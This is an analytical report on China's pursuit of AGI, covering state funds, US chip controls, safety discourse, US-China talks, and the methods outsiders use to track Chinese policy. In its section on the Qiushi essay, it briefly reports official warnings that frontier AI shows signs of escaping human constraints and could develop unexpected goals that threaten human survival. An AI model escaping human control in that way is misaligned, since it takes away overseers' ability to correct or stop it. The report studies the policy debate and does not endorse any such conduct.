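Local governments are the weakest part of this system. Their income from selling land-use rights, which paid for much of the earlier growth in guidance funds, fell from about 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024, according to the finance ministry. When the economy slowed in the late 2010s, many governments outside the richest cities began replacing equity investments with low-interest loans, which suit research less well, according to the Beijing private-equity executive. *China's next five-year bet on AI*, which Arcesati wrote shortly before the March 2026 plan, describes cash-strapped local governments joining the AI Plus campaign while many AI companies struggle to make a profit.

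The rules of June 2026 may save some of this money, because a province that merges five weak funds into one pays fewer managers and can make larger investments. But they also leave laboratories with unusual projects fewer funds to apply to. When Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai each have several funds, a laboratory rejected by one can try another, which it cannot do within a province that has merged its funds into one with a single list of approved fields.

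Private managers are finding it harder to start funds. The securities regulator's local offices and provincial financial authorities must now assess a new fund manager before it can register as a business. In June 2026, no private equity or venture capital manager won approval to register, for the first time in 12 years, according to China Money Network's *China’s Venture Ecosystem Faces Transformation Amid Stricter Regulations and State Capital Influence* (2026). The month without approvals may only reflect officials learning a new procedure. But Yue (2026), in *Stricter Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China’s Venture Ecosystem*, expects the rules to produce a market dominated by well-funded state funds, so the state's share could rise further.

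Unprofitable AI companies make renewal harder because a fund cannot wait for dividends and has to sell its shares. Selling is usually most profitable after a stock market listing. China Daily's *Funding the tech future* (2026) reports that 111 companies listed on mainland exchanges in 2025 and raised more than 125 billion yuan, 86% more than in 2024. Nearly half of the money went to science and technology.

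Few investments end that way, however. In June 2026, Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to boost oversight of private investment funds* (2026) put the number of projects backed by private equity and venture capital funds at more than 100,000, with 4.7 trillion yuan of principal. At the 2025 rate, there is about one mainland listing a year for every 900 projects. The odds are better than this, because some companies list in Hong Kong or are bought by larger ones, and some of the 100,000 have closed or already repaid their investors. Xinhua adds that nearly 90% of companies on Shanghai's science and technology board had such backing before they listed. That shows how useful the funds are to companies that succeed, but it is weak evidence of how likely a backed company is to list.

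For now, high share prices help AI programmes. Zhipu, which several state-led funds backed in 2025, is now listed. If those funds can sell at close to its June 2026 share price, their sponsors will have the money for another round and a good argument for it. A fall in AI shares would remove both, and would probably also make private investors less willing to buy the stakes that state funds need to sell. The national venture capital fund could wait out several bad years, but a city fund that must repay its investors in 2027 would have to sell at a loss, ask for an extension or turn to the founders for the money.

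## Rivalry, safety, political control and jobs as forces on AGI policy

### Growth and control since 2017

The money that reaches Chinese AI companies depends partly on how strictly the government regulates them, and regulation has loosened and tightened several times since 2017. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) attributes these changes to how China's leaders rate the country's AI against America's and how well the economy is doing. Leaders loosen the rules and use AI as a source of growth when they feel technologically vulnerable, and reassert political control when they feel strong.

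| Phase | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind, but catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely level with the United States | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies; rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Softer rules, more attention to growth |
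| From early 2025 | Near the frontier, after DeepSeek | Weak | Unsettled |

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration drafted rules for generative AI that required developers to ensure "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and output, a standard no developer could have met. Scholars published objections, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version, issued in July, was much milder, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) was the second of its seven signatories. Beijing also put off its plans for a comprehensive AI law.

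The pattern is less regular than this example suggests. In the first phase the economy was growing fast and the government still left AI almost unregulated, so only the leaders' sense of being behind can explain the light rules. The only full crackdown came when Xi was also closing down private tutoring companies and enforcing strict pandemic controls. AI rules may have tightened then because the government was tightening control over almost everything.

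The account gives no clear forecast for 2026, because technical confidence and a weak economy point in opposite directions. Confidence was high in public. According to aisafetychina, Premier Li Qiang told the legislature in March that Chinese models were leading the world's open-source ecosystem. In *从技术变革到全球治理* (2026), Zhou Li argues that the gap with the United States keeps narrowing, and cites Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came fourth among 189 models in one independent comparison. The economy looked weak, judging by the Politburo's decision to make domestic demand its main priority for the year.

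The government responded by promoting and restricting AI at the same time. In the March work report, Li promised faster adoption of AI agents and support for open-source developers, and for the first time in that document called for better AI governance. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. This proposal is meant to keep valuable technology in China, whereas the crackdown of 2020 to 2022 targeted the power of large companies and online content. Singer and Sheehan's two causes help explain particular decisions, but the swing between growth and control does not predict AGI policy well. Leaders could tighten control over AI companies because they value AGI research, and that research might then get more state support as well.

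### American chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Singer and Sheehan judge that the first round had only a modest effect, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the limits. The latest round took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A client alert from a law firm, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes three main changes:

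- Data centres need a licence to use advanced chips to supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Before this, a Chinese developer could rent chips abroad that it could not import.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers.
- Foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, have fewer ways to clear Chinese-designed chips without a licence.

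The last change affects chips for phones, cars and optical networks as well as AI servers. Zheng (2026), in the *Economic Observer*'s *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？*, explains that a foundry could previously approve a Chinese commercial chip itself after checking that it had no more than 30 billion transistors. That route is now closed for chips made with 16-nanometre or finer technology. Their designers must ask the US government to rule that the chip is not controlled, wait for a licence, or find a factory in mainland China. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC has reportedly suspended the affected orders, though it had not answered Zheng's questions.

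Shares in companies that depend on foreign factories fell quickly. Enflame, which designs AI chips, lost 20% of its market value on the day the rule took effect, and Biren lost almost 25% on 25 November. By 1 December, shares in companies that might replace those factories were rising. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) reported gains for makers of chip equipment and memory, and for suppliers of Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

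Export controls strengthen the case for self-reliance because every new round gives officials a reason to spend more on domestic chips and buyers a reason to accept them. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the nationalist newspaper Global Times, already presents the controls this way. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June 2026, before the latest rule, that the two companies were set to dominate the supply of chips for China's AI servers as Nvidia retreated.

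Memory is the most obvious gap in that supply. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor so that data reaches it fast enough. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, finds that no Chinese company yet makes it in volume, and that Huawei ships its own without naming the manufacturer. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, had revenue of 118.7 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, about seven times the figure a year earlier, partly because a worldwide shortage had raised prices. But the cost of memory hurts Chinese AI chip designers. The Russian trade site CNews (2026) reported in September that some had raised their prices by as much as 50% in two months.

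### What Chinese buyers do when they can buy

The US government now licenses sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip one tier below the best. This provides a limited test of whether China lacks the chips for AGI or the desire for it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" for the H200. Bessent attributes this to China wanting to build its own chips, though he thinks it is probably many years behind in doing so.

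If Beijing is discouraging purchases to protect Huawei and its domestic rivals, that is fairly strong evidence against an urgent AGI programme. A government that thought AGI was close and decisive would want every good chip it could get, from any supplier. But Bessent has political reasons to say that the controls are working and China is behind. A more ordinary explanation is that Chinese companies were renting better chips abroad and didn't need to import the H200.

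The new rule should help show which of these explanations is right. Zheng reports that existing overseas services have a 90-day transition period, which would end in mid-February 2027. If H200 orders rise sharply after that, renting probably explained the shortage of orders. If they stay low while developers complain about computing power, Beijing is probably prioritizing its chip industry over its most advanced AI laboratories.

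China's pursuit of self-reliance in chips can also compete with an AGI effort for the same factories. Designers of phone and car chips who lose access to TSMC will look for capacity on China's advanced production lines, which AI chips also need. Officials would then have to choose who gets that capacity, and a carmaker with an idle assembly line may have a stronger claim than a laboratory that wants to train a larger model.

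The controls entrench China's chip policy and slow any AGI effort that depends on very large training runs. They also push research in other directions. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes Chinese developers' interest in other kinds of progress to both industry constraints and Beijing's priorities, and a laboratory with few chips has good reason to study robotics or training methods that need less computing power. The controls are unlikely to end the effort, since Chinese laboratories' models have stayed within months of the best American ones through four years of restrictions.

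### Whether an American project would provoke a Chinese one

Some Americans want their government to run an AGI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and a congressional commission recommended one in 2024. Critics reply that this could create the Chinese competitor it was meant to beat. The writer Benjamin Todd made this argument in notes from a two-week trip to China. Conversations there gave Todd the impression that the country had considerable technical competence but little money or political will for AGI. Most people Todd asked said they didn't know what might change that. One suggestion was that a high-profile, state-led American project would do it fastest, especially if its stated purpose was American dominance.

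Todd concluded that anyone who wants the United States to keep its lead should avoid drawing attention to AGI or, if the project goes ahead, should want much stricter export controls. The notes are weak evidence of what Beijing would do, because they record a suggestion made privately by people whose access to the leadership is unknown, in answer to a question that most of the others could not answer.

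Chinese leaders have reacted quickly to American advances before, which gives the argument more support. American missile-defence plans helped to persuade Deng Xiaoping to start the 863 programme in 1986, and ChatGPT led Beijing to soften its AI rules within months. But only the first case led to a national research programme. After ChatGPT, the government helped many companies and did not pick one to build AGI.

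American policy in 2026 offers a partial test, because Washington has moved some way towards the kind of project Todd's contacts described. The Trump administration's preferred term for AI is now "super intelligence". The Commerce Department's export-control bureau used it in the title of its November announcement, BIS (2026), *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, which promised to keep sensitive technology from threatening American security. Matt Sheehan reports in Thompson that Bessent has said "it's all over" if the United States loses AI to China. Zhou's essay, written for Chinese readers, mentions the $500 billion Stargate project and reports that Bessent has encouraged leading AI companies to discuss placing about 5% of their shares in a vehicle chosen by the government.

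Talk of American dominance has apparently not been enough to prompt a Chinese AGI project, since no sign of one has appeared. Xi called for major AI projects in July but did not mention AGI, and the clearest new measures concern chips and the spread of AI through industry. A secret programme could exist, though a large one would be hard to hide from chip and electricity suppliers. It may also be too early to tell, because a Chinese response to events in autumn 2026 might first appear in the March 2027 budget.

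Some Chinese thinkers doubt that the American approach is worth copying. In *China's AI Strategy*, the international relations scholar Di Dongsheng sees China's AI industry as more resilient than America's. A Mercator Institute researcher who introduces the translation calls the American pursuit of superintelligence a costly and risky bet. To anyone who agrees, a bigger American bet is a reason to wait and see whether it fails. Sheehan accepts that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, each afraid to slow down alone, but doubts that superintelligence would give either a decisive military advantage. Chinese leaders who share that doubt would feel less need to match an American project.

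China has also tended to respond to American pressure in the area where it was applied. American chip controls, for example, led China to spend more on chips. If a US government project simply gave American companies more data centres, China would probably build more too. China would be more likely to start an AGI programme in response to a powerful American system that it could not buy or copy. The system's demonstrated capability would then matter more than the project's name or size, and Todd's advice to keep quiet would help only until that capability became visible. A state-led American project would still be the pressure most likely to entrench an AGI effort in China, because it would give Chinese officials the national security argument they already have for chips.

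### The *Qiushi* warning and the calls to slow down

The fear that AI could escape human control might slow AGI research. The five-year plan has more on AI risk than any earlier one. It calls for risk management over the full life of an AI system, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in wording close to Xi's at the April 2025 study session. But aisafetychina notes that the only dangers the plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy, none of which requires human-level AI.

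Official language became more specific later in the year. In September the government published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which names loss of control as a risk, according to Nicolas Miailhe of the group AI Safety Connect in 张 (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*. The strongest warning came on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay signed Qing Yuan, states that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival.

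An intelligence explosion usually means that AI systems improve themselves, or build better successors, faster than people can follow. The Chinese phrase is 智能爆发, and the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that some Chinese readers take it more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. The first meaning is more natural here, given the talk of unexpected goals and human survival.

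Sheehan calls the passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi* belongs to the Central Committee, so its editors are unlikely to have printed such a claim if they thought senior officials would object. But an essay is much less than a policy, since it ranks below a Politburo readout and sets no task for any ministry. Qing Yuan quotes Xi's July speech in Shanghai but does not attribute the warning about human survival to him. Some readers take the warning as the journal's own view.

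The rest of the essay also limits what officials can draw from it. The warning takes up one sentence, at the end of a paragraph on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan asks for laws, monitoring, firm red lines and human control of AI, but also wants "reasonable" room for industry to experiment and does not call for slower development. Qing Yuan attacks "unilateral export controls" for splitting the industry and damaging trust, and recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Those are sensible places to build trust, but cooperation on them would do little about an intelligence explosion.

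Some Chinese companies are trying to bring about the first stage of the danger described in the essay. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". If officials had treated the essay as an instruction, acting against these plans would have been an obvious first step.

China's reaction to an American proposal gives a better idea of how it would receive a slowdown. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic published an essay calling for the industry to pace the development of new models. Two days later the foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", and Global Times called it a "Cold War script". Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, point out that Amodei also wanted tighter chip controls on China and a crackdown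 on "distillation", the training of Chinese models on the output of American ones. They found that most of the official anger was about how Amodei and others talk about China, and that little of it addressed pacing itself.

Outside government, Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism than rejection. Many Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives or thought the plan could not work, and some influential people in AI policy said privately that they were worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing. That leaves some room for a different proposal that does not require China to accept a permanent American lead. But few, if any, Chinese officials have yet publicly asked the country's laboratories to slow down.

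Safety concerns are more likely to redirect AGI research than to end it. They could bring more testing, monitoring and state supervision of the most capable systems. They could even entrench the research, because leaders who came to believe in an intelligence explosion might decide it was too important to abandon but too dangerous to leave to private companies, and move it into a national programme.

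### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China made several promises on AI risk during 2026, after starting the year with little in common on the issue. Trump and Xi had met three times by November, and a fourth meeting was due in Miami in December (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Shortly before the September meeting, both sides dismissed the idea of a slowdown. Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president (ChinaTechNews, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). At the meeting, they agreed to set up a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Trump still said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

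Bessent announced a wider plan on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a new dialogue on "superintelligence", in which the two countries would share methods for testing advanced models and have a direct channel for alerts. After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Bessent added that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI.

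Nobody has published a text of these guardrails. According to jacquesthibs, China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, so most of what outsiders know comes from American officials describing their own success. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI regulation on the same day, and that Xi asked for coordination on safety and for AI to stay under human control. Xi's position is consistent with his speech in Shanghai in July.

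As described, the promises would not slow an AGI effort in either country. The military promise restricts how armed forces use AI but leaves companies free to develop it. Sharing test methods could improve safety without delaying any model, and an alert channel matters only after something has gone wrong. Bessent told CNBC the day after the meeting that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. The talks could still have a small effect on Chinese institutions. If they are held regularly, some Chinese officials will have to prepare positions on superintelligence, which no known office in Beijing is responsible for today.

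### Content rules and control of laboratories

The Party's oldest worry about AI is what people might read. Rules issued in 2023 require companies to register chatbots and similar services with the Cyberspace Administration, which tests how they answer politically sensitive questions. The agency still accepted 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials have become less anxious about chatbots because a bad answer reaches one user, while a social media post can reach millions.

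Content rules mainly slow the release of products. Complying with them takes money and staff, but they matter less for models used only inside an AGI laboratory, because the public never sees the output. The burden could grow as the technology advances, since testing a chatbot on a list of forbidden questions is much easier than predicting what an agent will write after weeks of independent work. A laboratory that depends on sales might then prefer to build narrower systems or sell to factories, where politics seldom comes up.

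Control over the laboratories themselves may matter more. After DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, officials in Zhejiang province reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's managers and told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports. The authorities also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. These measures suggest that the state values frontier research enough to guard it against theft, whatever its view of AGI.

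These controls also make the research harder. Scientists who cannot travel learn less from foreign colleagues, and others may decide to work elsewhere before they become important enough to restrict. Developers would lose customers if foreign access to the best Chinese models were limited, and such limits could end the open releases that have made DeepSeek and Moonshot known abroad. Political control would probably both slow frontier research and entrench it, because it would cut the laboratories off from foreign money and talent and tie them more closely to the state.

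### Jobs and AI law

Employment is the pressure that conflicts most directly with the purpose of AGI. Companies such as Alibaba value AGI because it could do most human work, while the Party has promised its citizens jobs. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the government then stopped publishing the figure for a time. The five-year plan mentions employment repeatedly. According to aisafetychina, the government undertakes to monitor AI's effect on the labour market, help companies keep staff, retrain workers and support those who lose their jobs. It also counts on AI to create new work. Early in 2026 it announced a separate policy on AI and employment, and the State Council's office issued opinions on the subject in October.

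AI Plus is likely to threaten jobs well before AGI does, because it is putting existing systems into factories and offices now. If unemployment rose, officials would probably first press the companies dismissing people to keep staff or introduce AI more slowly. Research laboratories employ and dismiss few people, so the pressure would reach them indirectly, through weaker sales and through ministries that preferred to fund tools that help workers rather than replace them. Job losses are therefore more likely to redirect AGI research than to end it, unless a system arrived that could replace large numbers of graduates within a year or two. The Party might well delay the release of such a system, even if it had funded the research.

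Slower adoption of AI would also weaken the economic growth that Beijing wants from it. China has reasons to automate because its population is ageing and its workforce is shrinking, but the government worries about unrest and so has reasons to do it gradually. The plan leaves officials to decide case by case how to balance these aims.

Work on AI legislation is speeding up after a slow start. In March 2026 the justice minister promised to "accelerate research and legislation", and the NDRC called for progress on AI laws and a framework to prevent safety risks. The legislature's standing committee repeated the previous year's promise to strengthen its research on AI legislation, but this time gave AI its own sentence. aisafetychina concluded that a comprehensive AI law was not imminent and expected more changes to existing laws, like the passage on AI safety that legislators had recently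 added to the Cybersecurity Law.

Some proposals at the same session went further. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, called for a system of AI emergency management across several departments, with regular drills. Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the security company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities could escape human control. Qi had a commercial reason to give this warning, since his company sells protection against cyberattacks, but he gave it publicly in Beijing eight months before *Qiushi* printed a similar one.

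A law would outlast a campaign or a five-year plan, and its effect on AGI would depend on what it regulated. Rules on finished products would leave research mostly unaffected. A requirement to test powerful models during training could slow the leading laboratories by weeks or months. It would also require an office with the staff and computing power to run the tests, and this office would be the first part of the Chinese state whose work depended on knowing how close the country's laboratories were to AGI.

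## How observers track China's commitment and why they disagree

Several groups of researchers outside China follow the country's work towards AGI and its government's interest in it. They translate policy documents, count words, search research databases, analyse the Party's newspaper and question specialists. Each method picks up different evidence, which partly explains why careful people disagree about whether China is racing to build AGI.

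### Collections of documents

The simplest method is to collect and translate official documents. DigiChina and CSET translate selected texts in full and add notes. Readers get the exact wording, which matters when an argument depends on whether officials promise to "explore" a goal or "build" it. But translators can cover only a small part of what ministries and cities publish, and they usually pick a document because somebody already thinks it matters.

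zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index on the AI platform Hugging Face, lists 40 documents from July 2017 to October 2026. Users can browse by year or topic and read a plain-English summary of documents that have no translation. The Chinese term for AGI is not in any of the 40 titles. The six documents from 2026 are about chatbots that imitate people, AI agents, AI in the software industry, safety, technology exports and jobs.

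The index fairly reflects what occupied Chinese regulators in 2026, but it is weak evidence about AGI because it mainly collects documents on AI governance. It omits the two national texts that matter most here, the fifteenth five-year plan and the Politburo's 2023 statement. Its coverage is also uneven, with 16 documents for 2024 and six for most of 2026, so anyone who mistook it for a complete record would conclude that Chinese AI policymaking had slowed sharply.

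### Why counts of "AI" differ

On its web page *Artificial Intelligence*, the Berlin institute MERICS charts how many Chinese policy documents mention AI and which other terms appear in them. Counting words this way is faster than translating the documents. MERICS concludes from the large number of documents that AI is a priority, and from terms such as "real economy" that officials want AI to serve industry. Another frequent term is 安全, which MERICS translates as "security / safety". Because the Chinese word covers both meanings, the count can't show whether officials are worried about spies, accidents or systems that escape control.

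Counts of how often the fifteenth five-year plan mentions AI differ by more than 20. Concordia AI, in aisafetychina, examines "all 30 mentions", while Martin Chorzempa counted 52. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence more than 50 times* draws on Chinese and Hong Kong newspapers. None of them explains the counting method, so the reason for the gap is uncertain.

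The counts probably differ because the higher figures include every appearance of the term, while Concordia counted passages. A paragraph with "AI" once in its heading and three times in its text would count as four mentions by the first method and one by the second. If 52 appearances fall into 30 passages, the average is 1.7 per passage, which is plausible. Although the Chamber was describing the draft that delegates received before the vote, the legislature is unlikely to have cut 20 mentions of a favoured technology within days.

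Counts could also differ because of the language of the text. Translators often write "AI agents" for 智能体, which does not contain the Chinese term for artificial intelligence, so an English version may have more mentions of AI than the original.

Both totals are correct. The number of appearances is a reasonable measure of how prominent AI is, and the number of passages is closer to how many separate points the government makes about it. But it would be a mistake to compare 30 in one plan, counted one way, with 52 in another, counted the other way, and even two counts made the same way need several corrections.

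The easiest correction is for length. A document twice as long will probably mention everything about twice as often, so an analyst should compare mentions per thousand characters. This correction makes little difference to Chorzempa's comparison of 52 mentions in the new plan with six in the 2021 plan, because the new plan would have to be almost nine times as long for length alone to explain the rise. The correction matters much more for newspapers. As *People's Daily* grew, the share of its articles that appeared on the front page fell from 52% in the third quarter of 1946 to 5.8% in the second quarter of 2010.

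Slogans also inflate the number of mentions. "AI Plus" contains the term for AI, so each use of the policy's name counts as a mention even though it adds no new policy. Many other phrases in the plan repeat the AI Plus opinions, so an analyst looking for change should set them aside. The half-sentence on AGI then stands out, though it is only one of 52 mentions, or about 2%.

Translation causes the most trouble for the term "AGI". A search for "AGI" would miss the sentence in EUCLERA's version of the plan, which uses "general AI". Searching the Chinese text for 通用人工智能 solves that problem but also finds the 2017 phrase that probably means general-purpose mathematical models. It may also miss the 2026 plan's promise of a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", since the English wording lacks "artificial". The only safe procedure is to search for several related terms and read every result.

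Even a well-corrected count can mislead if officials avoid a subject on purpose. According to the Mercatus Center, *People's Daily* used the word "US" more often for a while after China joined the World Trade Organization, and less often once Xi Jinping became leader. The United States did not become less important to China under Xi. Mercatus suggests that the newspaper chose to keep quiet because it had little good to say about the country. A fall in mentions of AGI could similarly mean either that leaders had lost interest or that they had started to treat it as sensitive.

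### CSET's watchboard

In 2022 Hannas and colleagues at CSET built a prototype "watchboard" to warn analysts of progress towards general AI in China. It tracks who is doing the research, which word counts cannot show. They started with about 30 organisations and added Chinese presenters at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at institutes for brain-inspired AI, and researchers who had published relevant journal articles. They also wrote three lists: general signs of progress, research areas that could cause problems, and keywords in Chinese and English.

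The team planned to maintain a list of 100 to 200 keywords and regularly search for them in news, websites, a large collection of scholarly papers, and its own database. Human analysts would check the resulting alerts.

A 2017 international survey of AGI programmes dropped Xiamen University, where an "artificial brain" project had ended in 2011. The CSET team searched again in 2021 and found a new AI institute, a professor writing about obstacles to AGI, and 93 papers that the university's researchers had written with Tencent. It concluded that the university was moving back towards AGI, though it had not found a "hot" programme there. Some of the evidence is only loosely tied to AGI. The team treated machine vision and pattern recognition as precursors of AGI, but they are also needed for tasks such as sorting parcels.

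The failure concerned Wuhan, where the team had noticed two government grants for brain research, of $10.2 million and $2.8 million. The average grant on its list was under $120,000, so it excluded these two from its totals as outliers. It then missed the opening of an AI computing centre in Wuhan in May 2021 and the announcement that month of a platform for general AI. All of this information was public, and the team already had part of it in its files.

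The watchboard is more useful for finding research than for determining who wanted it. State grants are some evidence of commitment, but Xiamen and Tencent could write 93 papers together without any instruction from Beijing.

### Predicting policy from the front page

Chan and Zhong (2018), in *Reading China*, use the layout of *People's Daily* to detect changes in government priorities. Party leaders control the newspaper closely, and it often promotes a policy before the government adopts it. The researchers assembled 1.9 million articles from 1946 to early 2019 and calculated a Policy Change Index for each quarter in four steps:

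1. They take the previous five years of articles and record which ones were on the front page.
2. They use 80% of those articles to train a model that predicts from an article's text, length and date whether it was on the front page.
3. They test the model on the remaining 20%, and then on articles from the new quarter.
4. They take the difference between the two test scores, ignoring whether it is positive or negative.

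The score is F1, a standard measure that combines precision (how many of the predicted front-page articles really were on the front page) with recall (how many of the real ones the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Policy Change Index = |F1 for the past five years − F1 for the new quarter|

Simple accuracy would not work, because only 11.8% of the articles are on the front page. A model that always predicted "inside page" would be right about 88% of the time without distinguishing front-page articles from the rest. If a model scores 0.70 on the past five years and 0.50 on the new quarter, the index is the difference, 0.20. The editors have apparently changed their view of what belongs on the front page, and a change of policy may follow.

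The index rose sharply months before several turning points, including the start of economic reform in 1978. It is less useful when the government acts without a publicity campaign beforehand, as it did with the 4 trillion yuan stimulus of 2008. The index also cannot show how long a new policy will last. Chan and Zhong have published their code but cannot release the newspaper data, which makes their results harder to reproduce.

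The index is hard to use for AGI mainly because it covers every subject at once. One sentence in a Politburo readout would hardly affect it. A national AGI campaign might, but if the campaign were large enough to change the front page for three months, anyone who read the newspaper would notice it without the index.

### What interviews add

Some observers interview specialists, who know things that officials never write down. Thompson, for example, spent two weeks calling and emailing experts, read the sources they recommended and arranged their answers under seven questions. Such interviews are useful for detecting a change of mood, but the result depends on whom the interviewer contacts, and readers usually cannot check what the experts heard in private.

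The physicist Steve Hsu's account of meetings with Chinese investors, officials and researchers in 2024 shows that such reports are useful but go out of date quickly. The writer Gwern summarises it in a comment on Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race, but he did find a "quiet confidence" that China could catch up later with anything important. By this account, nobody would risk a billion dollars on a single training run without explicit support from the very top.

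Hsu had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science, so this evidence against Hsu's usual view deserves more weight. But the remark about the billion dollars may already be wrong, because within two years DeepSeek had raised about $23 billion with no public instruction from China's top leaders.

### What counts as racing

The dispute over an AGI race became prominent in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made an AGI program its first recommendation. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for a "Manhattan Project-like program", with multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and the highest defence priority for their supplies. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

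The journalist Garrison Lovely, writing in Obsolete, went through the 793-page report and found AGI mentioned only in the sections that recommend racing to build it. Nothing in the report supported Helberg's claim. Lovely asked why the commissioners would leave out solid evidence if they had it, but did not conclude that China was definitely not racing.

The recommendation does not strictly depend on the claim. Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to get there first. That argument could hold even if China were moving slowly, but wartime urgency would be much harder to justify if the main rival had not started.

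Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. The Commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, and adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Lovely points out that these are two different standards. In the Jamestown Foundation article, Matthew Johnson uses the term much more broadly and counts general-purpose models and widely used agents as progress towards a national AGI goal.

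ChinaTalk uses a much stricter standard. In its staged debate, a government counts as taking AGI seriously only if it believes that AI will probably surpass humans in essentially all areas within years, not decades, and invests accordingly. ChinaTalk gave the sceptic the stronger case in 2025, largely because it found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI so soon.

Johnson and ChinaTalk could therefore both be right about some of the same facts. A government might support broadly capable AI for many years without expecting human-level systems soon. Johnson would call that an AGI strategy, but ChinaTalk would not call it a race. ChinaTalk's definition fits the word "race" better, because a race implies a goal that competitors think they can reach and a reason to reach it first. But it is too strict a test of commitment. The United States committed to landing people on the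 Moon without expecting to do it within two or three years, and a Chinese AGI programme with a budget and a target of 2045 would be a real commitment too.

### Which evidence people choose

In Washington, the most familiar evidence of China's commitment is its 2017 goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, calls the goal a fixture of practically every congressional briefing. Lovely argues that it is more ordinary than it sounds, because the plan's target of 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry was only a little above commercial forecasts for the Chinese market in 2030. This is a useful correction, but neither the date nor the sales target is much evidence of China's ambitions for AGI. A country could build AGI before earning much from it, or sell a lot of factory software without trying to build AGI.

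In an essay for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke start from the Party's economic goals. They cite the Central Committee's reform resolution of July 2024, AI Plus, and the lack of any sign of a Manhattan Project-style investment. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers see current AI methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. Johnson relies more on institutions and events with AGI in their names, such as Beijing's AGI institute, local contests, and a centre for AGI software that the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up in 2024.

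The evidence in The Wire China is closer to the leaders who would have to approve a national programme, so it should count for more on the question of national intent. But Johnson's examples show that the state pays for some AGI research, which is easy to miss in the top documents alone. Both articles came out before the five-year plan of March 2026. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that leaders had yet to make AGI a national priority or target. AGI is still not a national priority, but the claim about a target needs qualifying now that the government has promised to explore paths to it.

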